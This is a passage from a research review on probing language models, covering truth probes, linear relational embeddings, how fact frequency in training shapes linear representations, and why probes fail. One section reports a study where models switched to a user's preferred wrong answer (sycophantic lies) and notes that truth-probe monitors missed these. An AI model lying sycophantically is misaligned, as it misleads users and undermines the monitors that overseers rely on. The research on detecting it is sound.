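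In the main experiment, the vector added at the first layer was four times as long as a typical activation vector. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The probe was therefore close to its maximum accuracy while the model was still at chance, and the model learned to answer without any post-training.

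Some of the probe's success didn't depend on training the network. In the untrained network, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Its advantage over guessing was already about 30 percent as large as it would be after 8.4 billion tokens of training.

A second experiment, with random weights and no question in the prompt, helps to explain this. Even random attention carries traces of the altered sentence to later tokens. A probe immediately after the nine sentences was right 31.5 percent of the time, and one 256 tokens later, 21.5 percent. These experiments used a stronger injection, eight times the typical length. When the experimenters blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence after the injection layer, the change at those tokens disappeared completely.

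The comparison between the probe and the model is uneven because the probe was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model was given none. A model trained on only 8.4 billion tokens may also be unable to follow the question or the answer format. Asking it an ordinary question about the same list, such as which sentence mentions a dog, would show how much of the delay comes from difficulty with the question or format.

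The delay also concerns explicit answers. False context already changed Pythia's predictions at step 3,000, when the truth probe was barely above chance. False statements can change a model's next-word predictions even if the model doesn't understand a question about truth.

The gap between probe and model depends on where and how strongly the experimenters inject the vector. With the same strength at layer 6 of the released model, the probe scored 83.1 percent and the model 37.7 percent. With a vector of typical length at the first layer, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3 percent before training to 76.9 percent after 8.4 billion tokens. At some strengths, the probe did better at an early checkpoint than at the end of stage 1, so a probe's accuracy does not always improve steadily as a model trains.

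## Linear maps for factual recall and how often facts appear in training

A checkpoint's step number records how much text a model has trained on, but not how often any one fact appeared in it. By the same step, France and Paris may have appeared together many thousands of times, and an obscure star and its constellation only once or twice. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences to test whether they predict when a linear representation forms. They used a linear relational embedding (LRE) rather than a true/false probe. An LRE is a linear map plus a constant that approximates how a model gets from a subject (France) to an object (Paris) for one relation (capital city).

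### A map built from the network's own slopes

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed this method for transformers. They start from s, the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer. Their target is o, the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the first token of the object. Everything the network computes in between is a function o = F(s), which could be highly nonlinear. The LRE replaces it with

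o ≈ βWs + b.

W is the average Jacobian of F over eight example subjects. Each entry in a Jacobian is the rate at which one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. The constant b is the average, over the same examples, of F(s) minus the Jacobian times s. Hernandez and colleagues found that W underestimates how much o changes, so they multiply it by a number β greater than 1.

Suppose s and o were single numbers. If the network computed F(s) = 3s + 1, the slope would be 3 everywhere, and a map fitted on any examples would be exact. If it computed F(s) = s², the slopes at s = 1 and s = 3 would be 2 and 6. Averaging the two tangent lines gives W = 4 and b = −5, so with β = 1 the map predicts 15 at s = 5, but the true value is 25. An LRE works on new subjects only if the slopes are similar across the whole relation.

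Unlike a truth probe, an LRE is applied to the subject before the answer appears, and its output can correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Researchers also compute W from the network itself instead of training it on labels. A successful LRE is therefore evidence that the network's own step from subject to answer is close to linear, whereas a successful probe shows only that some weighted sum separates two classes.

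When an LRE fails, a trained linear map might still work. Hernandez and colleagues found that ordinary linear regression did worse than the LRE with the same number of examples, but they used only eight, which is very few for vectors with thousands of numbers.

### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues score an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same first token. Causality is the success rate of an intervention. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they take the output vector o′ of a musician who plays the guitar and look for a change Δs that moves the LRE's output from o to o′. With β = 1 this requires WΔs = o′ − o, so

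Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

They use an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W's output barely changes, because an exact inverse would magnify them enormously. They add Δs to the subject's vector, run the rest of the network, and count the edit as successful if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and kept only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the LRE reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's answer more than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

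An LRE can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J's top prediction was correct 2 percent of the time. Applying the LRE to the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54 percent of the time.

### Why training favours linear structure

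Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason for linear structure to form at all. They treat each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, so that "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. The network assigns a vector f(x) to each context and g(y) to each possible next token, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). It follows that

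ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose that in each context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word against the female word are the same for every such pair. Then f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) in all these contexts. The two difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to f(x) for all these contexts, so gender has a single direction in the rest of the space.

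Real text rarely has such evenly matched odds, so a second result covers contexts that determine the gender. The wrong gender should then have a probability of zero, which the network can approach only by making the product of the context vector and the difference vector ever larger. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns all the difference vectors towards the same direction. As in logistic regression without a penalty, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the widest margin. In their simulations, linear structure formed even when they chose the probabilities at random.

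The proofs use a simplified loss and cover only vectors at the network's output. They also don't explain why a model would have a linear map for capital cities but not for chief executives.

### Counting subjects and objects in the training text

Merullo and colleagues looked for that reason in the training data. They used 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They fitted LREs to the finished GPT-J and to OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B at eight checkpoints (41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens, then 1 and 2 trillion).

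OLMo's developers published its training data in order, so Merullo and colleagues could reconstruct each batch. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J they had only counts over whole documents, which are slightly higher because a document can be longer than a sequence.

They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. A model that predicts the same token for nearly every subject is easy to imitate with a map that ignores the subject. Their main causality score may be more lenient than the original, since they separately list a "hard" version that requires the intended answer to become the top prediction.

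Causality rose with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object. Above a certain number of co-occurrences, average causality exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 | The Pile | about 2,000 |
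| OLMo-1B | 1 | Dolma | about 4,000 |

The same threshold applied at every OLMo checkpoint. A relation that reached 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens already had a good linear map in OLMo-7B by then. If its facts kept appearing at the same rate, it would have about 49,000 co-occurrences by 2 trillion tokens. Another relation might need all 2 trillion tokens to reach 1,000.

Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this in their abstract, but the claim in their conclusion that relations below the threshold "will not yield LREs" is stronger than their results support. The numbers also depend on the cut-off of 0.9.

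### One checkpoint, different onsets

If these thresholds hold, the onset for a relation depends on how often its facts appear in training, as well as on training length and model size. The next table divides each threshold by a made-up rate of co-occurrence, assuming the facts are spread evenly through the training text.

| Average co-occurrences per billion tokens | OLMo-7B reaches 1,000 after | OLMo-1B reaches 4,000 after |
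|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
| 10 | 100 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
| 1 | 1 trillion tokens | 4 trillion tokens |

At the 209-billion-token checkpoint, OLMo-7B should have linear maps for the first two relations but might have none for the third. An experimenter who tested only the second relation at that checkpoint could find a map in OLMo-7B but not in OLMo-1B, and conclude that OLMo-1B was too small to have one. At 419 billion tokens, both models should have a map for this relation. For the third relation, the difference between the models could last until the final checkpoint.

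Differences in how often facts appear in training could also help explain why the truth probe on Pythia-6.9B improved gradually, and why Azaria and Mitchell's probe did better on some topics than others. But Merullo and colleagues' thresholds may not apply to truth probes, because they did not train any.

### When recall and linearity disagree

Across relations, causality in OLMo-7B also correlated with accuracy (0.74). Merullo and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model five solved examples before each question. In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Two relations departed from this pattern in opposite directions.

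OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but causality was only 44 percent. Each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average in the whole training text. One possible explanation is that the model works out some answers from the stars' names. For example, "rho01 Cnc" contains the standard abbreviation for Cancer, so a model that knows the abbreviation can answer without having memorized that star's constellation.

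Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found another possible cause in OLMo-3-7B. When they decoded what the model associates with "rho01 Cnc", the top results included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computer numerical control. The LRE reads the subject's last token, where such a confusion would interfere most.

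For the relation between foods and countries, causality was 65 percent at an earlier checkpoint while accuracy was only 42 percent, and the gap closed with further training. Causality can exceed accuracy because an intervention succeeds if it produces the answer that the model gives for the other subject, even if that answer is wrong. Merullo and colleagues also found that LREs fitted on eight examples the model answered wrongly worked about as well as those fitted on correct ones. A model can therefore have a linear map for a relation before it knows most of the facts, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks memorised their facts long before a truth probe worked.

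The difference between recall and linearity can affect what a model learns next. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that language models had already learned and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned a model on some subjects, such as Paris (labeled "crab"), and tested it on others, such as Munich. They never gave the model the rule, so it had to use its existing knowledge of continents.

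Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's activations. Across 70 relations, this score correlated with success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The model's recall of the original answers correlated less strongly with that success, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects occurred in training text. Linear readability therefore doesn't just reflect how famous the subjects are, though they didn't control for how often subject and answer appeared together.

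### A weaker correlation in a newer model

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the frequency comparison on OLMo-3-7B with 28 relations, and co-occurrence mattered less:

| Frequency of | OLMo, correlation with causality | OLMo-3-7B, rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |

With 28 relations, a rough 95 percent interval for the value of 0.46 runs from 0.1 to 0.7, which is too wide to show whether co-occurrence or object frequency is the better predictor in the newer model. The two columns are also not directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness in a finished model and counted documents instead of training sequences.

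They found that faithfulness correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with how readily the model's answer came up when the prompt said only that the subject "is known for" something, without naming the relation, than with any of these counts. They suggest that a relation has a good LRE when its answers are prominent among the model's associations with the subject. Frequent co-occurrence could make an answer prominent, so the two explanations may be compatible.

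A smaller test held the relation fixed. OLMo-3-7B correctly gave the capitals of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, but the LRE reproduced only 12 of them. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original collection and 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes included Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Ivory Coast. The LRE did better on the more frequent group, as expected if frequency matters, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time.

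Scoring only the first token of each answer can distort such comparisons. When asked which university each of 91 people attended, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so an LRE can score well without identifying any university. Two relations about presidents and years at first had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00 because the first token was just a space. Leaving that mistake in would have lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

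Co-occurrence counts are imprecise. Searches for literal names miss indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and can confuse the football team with the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, and trained 12 models on the result. Even when both names appear, the text may not state the fact, since it can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. So a threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences doesn't mean that a model must train on a fact 1,000 times. Co-occurrence is an even cruder measure for eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, for which Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42.

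Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies from LRE scores. On relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time. Their estimates of co-occurrence were hardly better than always guessing the average, which is surprising if co-occurrence is what matters most. The researchers suggest that the co-occurrence counts may vary too little for this test.

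### Changing how often facts appear

Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without retraining models on altered data. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many answers are possible. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that fact frequency predicts correct recall across languages from early OLMo checkpoints onwards, but it includes no experiments that change the frequencies.

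Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, varied how often facts appeared in training. They mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography had five randomly chosen facts, such as a birth city and an employer. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies. The third column is approximate and based partly on their statement that each biography is repeated about 100 times when biographies make up 10 percent of 32 billion training tokens.

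| Biographies' share of training text | Total tokens (billions) | Appearances of each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 200 | almost none |
| 20% | 512 | 3,000 | almost none |
| 35–45% | 32 | 350–450 | rising with the share |

The model recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography 3,000 times, but it began to recall facts after a few hundred appearances when biographies made up a larger share of the text. The number of appearances therefore can't be the only factor. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by using its capacity on whatever helps most often, and when biographies fall below a certain share of the text, learning them reduces loss less than further improvement on web text does.

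Model size had a similar effect. With the biographies' share of the text fixed, recall stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose quickly to over 60 percent. The critical size was smaller when the biographies made up more of the text. The loss on held-out data, which is a continuous measure, also changed abruptly, so the jump doesn't come only from counting exact answers.

These results seem to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the same number of co-occurrences is enough at any checkpoint. In OLMo-7B, 1,000 co-occurrences were enough whether they came within 41 billion tokens or over 2 trillion, a nearly fifty-fold difference in rate. Model capacity could explain the discrepancy, since OLMo-7B has 100 times as many parameters as the model in the table, and common real facts may appear well above the minimum rate at which it stores them. OLMo-1B's higher threshold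 would fit this explanation, but a single small model is weak evidence.

Gu and colleagues measured recall, which can be high without a linear map, as with star constellations. No published experiment appears to have varied how often facts appear in training and then measured LREs. Fitting LREs to models trained on different shares of the same biographies would directly test whether exposure causes the linear map, and whether the map forms before or after the model can recall the facts.

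## What a failed probe in a weaker model does and does not show

A language model can recall facts accurately without the linear map that researchers look for, as OLMo-7B did with constellations. A failed probe rules out only one combination of probe type, label, layer, token position and number of training examples. Concluding that the weaker model doesn't represent truth, or the state of the board, requires more tests.

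### Missing information and unreadable information

In Othello, the moves determine the board. If a network's activations differ for every sequence of moves, they retain all the information about the board, even if the weights are random. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the board from them. So a failed board probe shows only that this probe couldn't extract the information, not that the information is missing.

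Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the same point about language. Let T be the label and R the activation vector. The mutual information between them is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, so researchers substitute the probe's average loss, which can't be lower. The result is a lower bound. If true and false statements are equally common and a probe always answers "50 percent", the bound is 0 bits, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 1.

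Even with strong probes, the bound can underestimate the information in a model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In six languages, the probes did worse on BERT's activations than on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes must have missed information in BERT's activations if every BERT vector is unique, because one could then identify the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector. BERT's activations would therefore contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors.

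Mutual information is also the wrong quantity for finding an onset. Even an untrained network's activations differ from sentence to sentence, so a probe that had itself learned where every city is could use them to label statements about cities. The mutual information is therefore the same whether or not the model has learned the facts. Pimentel and colleagues recommend instead studying how easily a probe can extract the information, though they don't propose a way to measure this.

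Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do. They choose a set V of permitted predictors and define the usable information as

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

The first term is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without the activations, and the second is the lowest with them. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is what a linear probe with unlimited labels would measure.

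In the simplified account of Othello-GPT, the best linear classifier gives black and white a probability of one half each, so the linearly usable information about a disc's colour is 0 bits. The usable information is 1 bit if V also includes small neural networks, or if the labels change to "mine" and "yours".

Computation can't increase mutual information with the label, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information with the sender's plans, but makes them much easier to predict. Similarly, a later layer or checkpoint can make truth easier to read from the same sentence.

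Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. For common sets of predictors, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The bound is larger for more complex sets of predictors, which overfit more easily.

### Seven explanations for one failure

A failed truth or world-state probe has at least seven possible explanations, each of which predicts something different about another test.

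| Explanation | Test that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The model gives the right answer no more probability than wrong ones, and the probe works on facts the model does know |
| The model has the fact but no truth variable | The model recalls the fact, but probes of every type fail at every layer and position, even with many labels |
| The model encodes a narrower feature | The probe works on familiar data but fails or reverses where that feature and the property disagree |
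| The model encodes the property under other labels | The same linear probe works with new labels, or with the old labels on cases where one set translates directly into the other |
| The code is nonlinear | A nonlinear probe works, linear ones fail under every plausible labelling, and controls show that the nonlinear probe isn't computing the answer itself |
| There are too few labels | Probe error keeps falling as the experimenter adds labels |
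| The layer, token or prompt is wrong | The same probe works at another layer or position, or with another prompt |

Several explanations can be true at once. A small model may have learned fewer facts and also have a weaker truth signal, which takes more labels to find. The last two explanations are worth testing first because they require no new theory of what the model represents. For example, Wu and Wei's formula predicts that a probe with 1,000 labels will perform near chance on a model where a probe with a million labels works well.

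The second explanation is the hardest to establish. Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks are the best candidates, since they memorised their facts thousands of batches before a linear probe could detect truth. But however many probes fail, an experimenter can conclude only that those probes could not detect truth, because it might be encoded in a more complicated way.

### When a probe learns something narrower than truth

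A probe can learn a narrow feature in a large model as well as a small one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its probes learned from true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. It then tested them on two kinds of lie in which truth separates from features that usually accompany it:

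- Sycophantic lies. The model first answered science and maths questions without any other context. It then answered them again after reading about a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the new answer counted as a lie.
- Expectation-inverted lies. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

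The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored above 0.95, so a weighted sum of the same activations could capture the relevant distinction. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

The meaning of the expectation-inverted score depends on the dataset's labels, which count true statements as lies. A probe that tracked factual truth should therefore score near 0. The probes scored about 0.55, so they followed neither factual truth nor this definition of honesty.

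The study concludes that general truth directions exist and that a probe trained on one kind of truth can fail to find them. The evidence for the second claim is strong, but the first depends on what "general" means. Suppose true and false statements on one topic differ only along a direction u, and those on another topic differ only along a perpendicular direction v. A probe trained on the first topic would do no better than chance on the second. A probe along u + v would classify both correctly, even though the model has no feature shared by the two topics.

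The study suggests that its general directions may be sums of this kind, because they didn't steer the model well. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A better check for a shared feature would be to train a probe on all kinds of truth except one and test it on the one left out.

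Nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence that a model has two separate notions of truth. The activations hardly vary along most of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in those dimensions and still classify statements alike. The ordinary cosine similarity of the probes' directions predicted how well they transferred with an R² of only 0.56. R² rose to 0.98 when the study gave more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more.

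### The wrong layer or the wrong prompt

Poulis and colleagues varied the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes classified simple city statements well from layer 4. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, but the probe became strong in later layers. Anyone who probed only layer 12, the layer at which Bürger and colleagues analysed their truth directions, would conclude that the model represents factual truth well and arithmetic truth poorly.

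The layer also affects what a successful probe measures. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction explained about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about a third. By the middle of the network, the general direction dominated. A weaker model probed at the same layer number might be at a different stage of this sequence, so a failure there may not hold at its other layers.

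A harder task can make transfer fail even when truth remains partly readable. Statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" came with a list of either two or five cities. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on the same task, so the activations contained a linear signal for it. The two probes may read the results of different computations, because comparing two cities doesn't require counting.

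A lack of ability could still explain the failed transfer, although Poulis and colleagues argue that the 0.82 rules it out. That figure is far from perfect, and they didn't measure the model's own answers. The model may count correctly on some lists and fail on others. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty and length changed together.

A probe that transfers poorly can transfer well when the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual tasks, the directions learned with and without these words were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to factual statements without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when a question about correctness came first. The new prompt also changed the last token from a full stop to a colon, but a control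 that ended in a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions appear.

Adding a question doesn't always help, though. With this prompt, a probe trained and tested on sums with three operations reached only 0.59. The experiment also used models trained to follow instructions. An early checkpoint might not process the question usefully, and then adding it wouldn't make truth easier to read.

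### Codes that a weighted sum cannot read

In a nonlinear code, the activations distinguish the classes, but no weighted sum of the activations does. For example, true statements might lie close to a central point and false ones in a ring around it. Distance from the centre distinguishes the two groups, but no straight line separates them, because any line through the ring leaves false statements on both sides. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which mutual information is high but usable information is low.

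Ravfogel and colleagues' simplest network contains a code like this just before normalisation, and the normalisation step makes the same information linear. A linear probe's failure at one point in a network is therefore only weak evidence that a probe would fail at the next.

There is little sign that simple nonlinear codes explain why truth probes fail in full-sized language models. Wu and Wei's probes with a hidden layer, applied at the last token, did no better than linear ones. These probes could still have missed a code spread over several tokens, or one too complex for a single hidden layer.

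A nonlinear probe that succeeds is also hard to interpret, because it may compute the label itself. Jin and Rinard's robot experiment gives a way to check this. Adding a second hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the instructions kept their original meanings, but by 9.4 points when all the meanings were changed. The extra layer mostly made the probe better at working out states from instructions, whatever the instructions meant.

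### Successes that mean little

If a powerful probe works on a weaker model and a modest one fails, the success may reflect the probe's power more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always be a verb, and trained the same probe to predict these tags. The tags follow no rule of language, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

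| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task about equally well, but the largest could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 and 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The two measures could also rank checkpoints differently if words became harder to identify from the activations during training.

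Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also regard a linear probe's failure as a sign that information is less accessible, not absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe, which contradicted the study's other tests. The study questions the assumption that a control score reflects only what the probe has learned.

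Control tasks work best when they match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

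Testing a truth probe on new topics largely serves the purpose of a control task, because the probe can't use memorised words that don't appear in the test set.

### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They repeat this with all the labels sent so far until none are left. The total is

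L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct labels in the next block.

The following made-up example has 800 true/false labels and two models whose probes finish equally well.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, model A | Bits per label, model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
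| Next 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 240 | 360 |

Probes trained on the full training set would perform equally well on both models, but model B's probe has a longer description length because it needs more labels to reach that performance. This makes description length useful for onset studies.

Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe needed far fewer examples to learn the real tags.

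### Decodable information and learned information

A probe can also succeed on a small model because of parts of the system that the experimenter trained for the test. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, call information decodable if a probe can extract it from a frozen model, and emergent only if it comes from the pretrained transformer weights. They trained four small models on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a linear probe had to mark the answer in the sentence. They scored the probe with F1, which measures how well the marked words match the correct ones.

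| Transformer weights (millions) | Untrained, F1 (%) | Pretrained, F1 (%) | Gain from pretraining in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24.2 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 | 25.3 | 39.6 | +0.5 |
| 18.9 | 25.5 | 43.6 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 | 26.1 | 44.7 | +3.6 |

In the first two columns of scores, pretraining helps at every size. But Griffiths and Musolesi also let the models' word vectors change while they trained the probe. In the smallest model, these vectors contain about 4 million weights, ten times as many as the frozen transformer layers. In the stricter test, they froze every word vector except the one for the marker between question and sentence. Most of the gain then disappeared, and what remained was statistically significant only in the two larger models.

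By the stricter test, the onset lies between 3.2 and 18.9 million weights. Griffiths and Musolesi reject that reading and blame the test, because a small network has to adapt to the task through a single trainable token. Linear probes on individual layers, with no changes to the word vectors, found some role information in all four models. At the final checkpoints, the best layer's F1 rose from about 17 percent in the smallest model to 31 percent in the largest.

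The explanation is plausible, but the layer probes should also be compared with probes on an untrained model. The layer probes scored about 10 points higher than probes on word vectors alone, and attention with random weights could account for some of that difference by mixing in context. The failure in the 3.2-million-weight model is also weak evidence either way. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1.9, the 95 percent interval for its gain runs from about −1.9 to +2.9, which includes the gain measured in the next larger model.

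### What a failure does support

The safest conclusion from a failed probe is that a monitor using the same probe on the same model will miss the same kind of case, whatever the explanation. For example, anyone relying on the truthfulness probes to catch sycophantic lies should treat 0.55 as a failure. Retraining on such lies fixes it, but the model's better representation doesn't help until someone has retrained and retested the monitor.

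A stronger conclusion requires an estimate of how often the test would miss a representation that exists. Suppose that before the test we give a model a 50 percent chance of having a linear truth direction, and that the probe never passes without one. If the probe would find an existing direction 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that there is one to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.35 / 0.85, or 41 percent.

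An experimenter can estimate this sensitivity by planting a signal. For example, they could add a small fixed vector to the activations of a random half of the statements, then train the usual probe to pick out that half. Repeating this with weaker vectors shows how weak a signal the probe can find with the available labels. If the truth probe then fails, any truth direction at that layer is probably weaker than the weakest signal the probe could detect, but this does not show that the model has no concept of truth.

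If probes fail at every layer, with good coverage of topics and an error curve that has stopped falling, this supports the broader claim that the information isn't linearly readable anywhere in the model. The model might still be able to use the information, because its own layers are nonlinear.

### From weak models to strong ones and back

A probe's failure on a weak model doesn't predict failure on a strong one, since truth probes usually improve with model size and training. But success on the stronger model doesn't explain why the first probe failed. The stronger model may have acquired a new representation, or it may have made an existing one prominent enough for a probe to find with the same number of labels.

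A probe that works on a weaker model may also fail on a stronger one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the versions trained as assistants. Post-training improved OLMo-3's probes on plain factual statements, so this kind of training can improve results on one truth test and worsen them on another.

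These results also show that probing can fail on the more fully trained model even when it works on the less trained one. The base model can be easier to probe for a particular distinction, even if it is a worse assistant.

Findings about individual neurons can also change with model size. Griffiths and Musolesi identified neurons that respond selectively to the agent of a sentence, the one who acts, and switched them off. In GPT-2, this lowered F1 on agent questions by 9.4 points at 124 million parameters but by 0.8 at 355 million. In Pythia, it lowered F1 by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and raised it by 0.5 at 410 million. Neurons that a small model depends on may therefore have no clear counterparts in a larger one.

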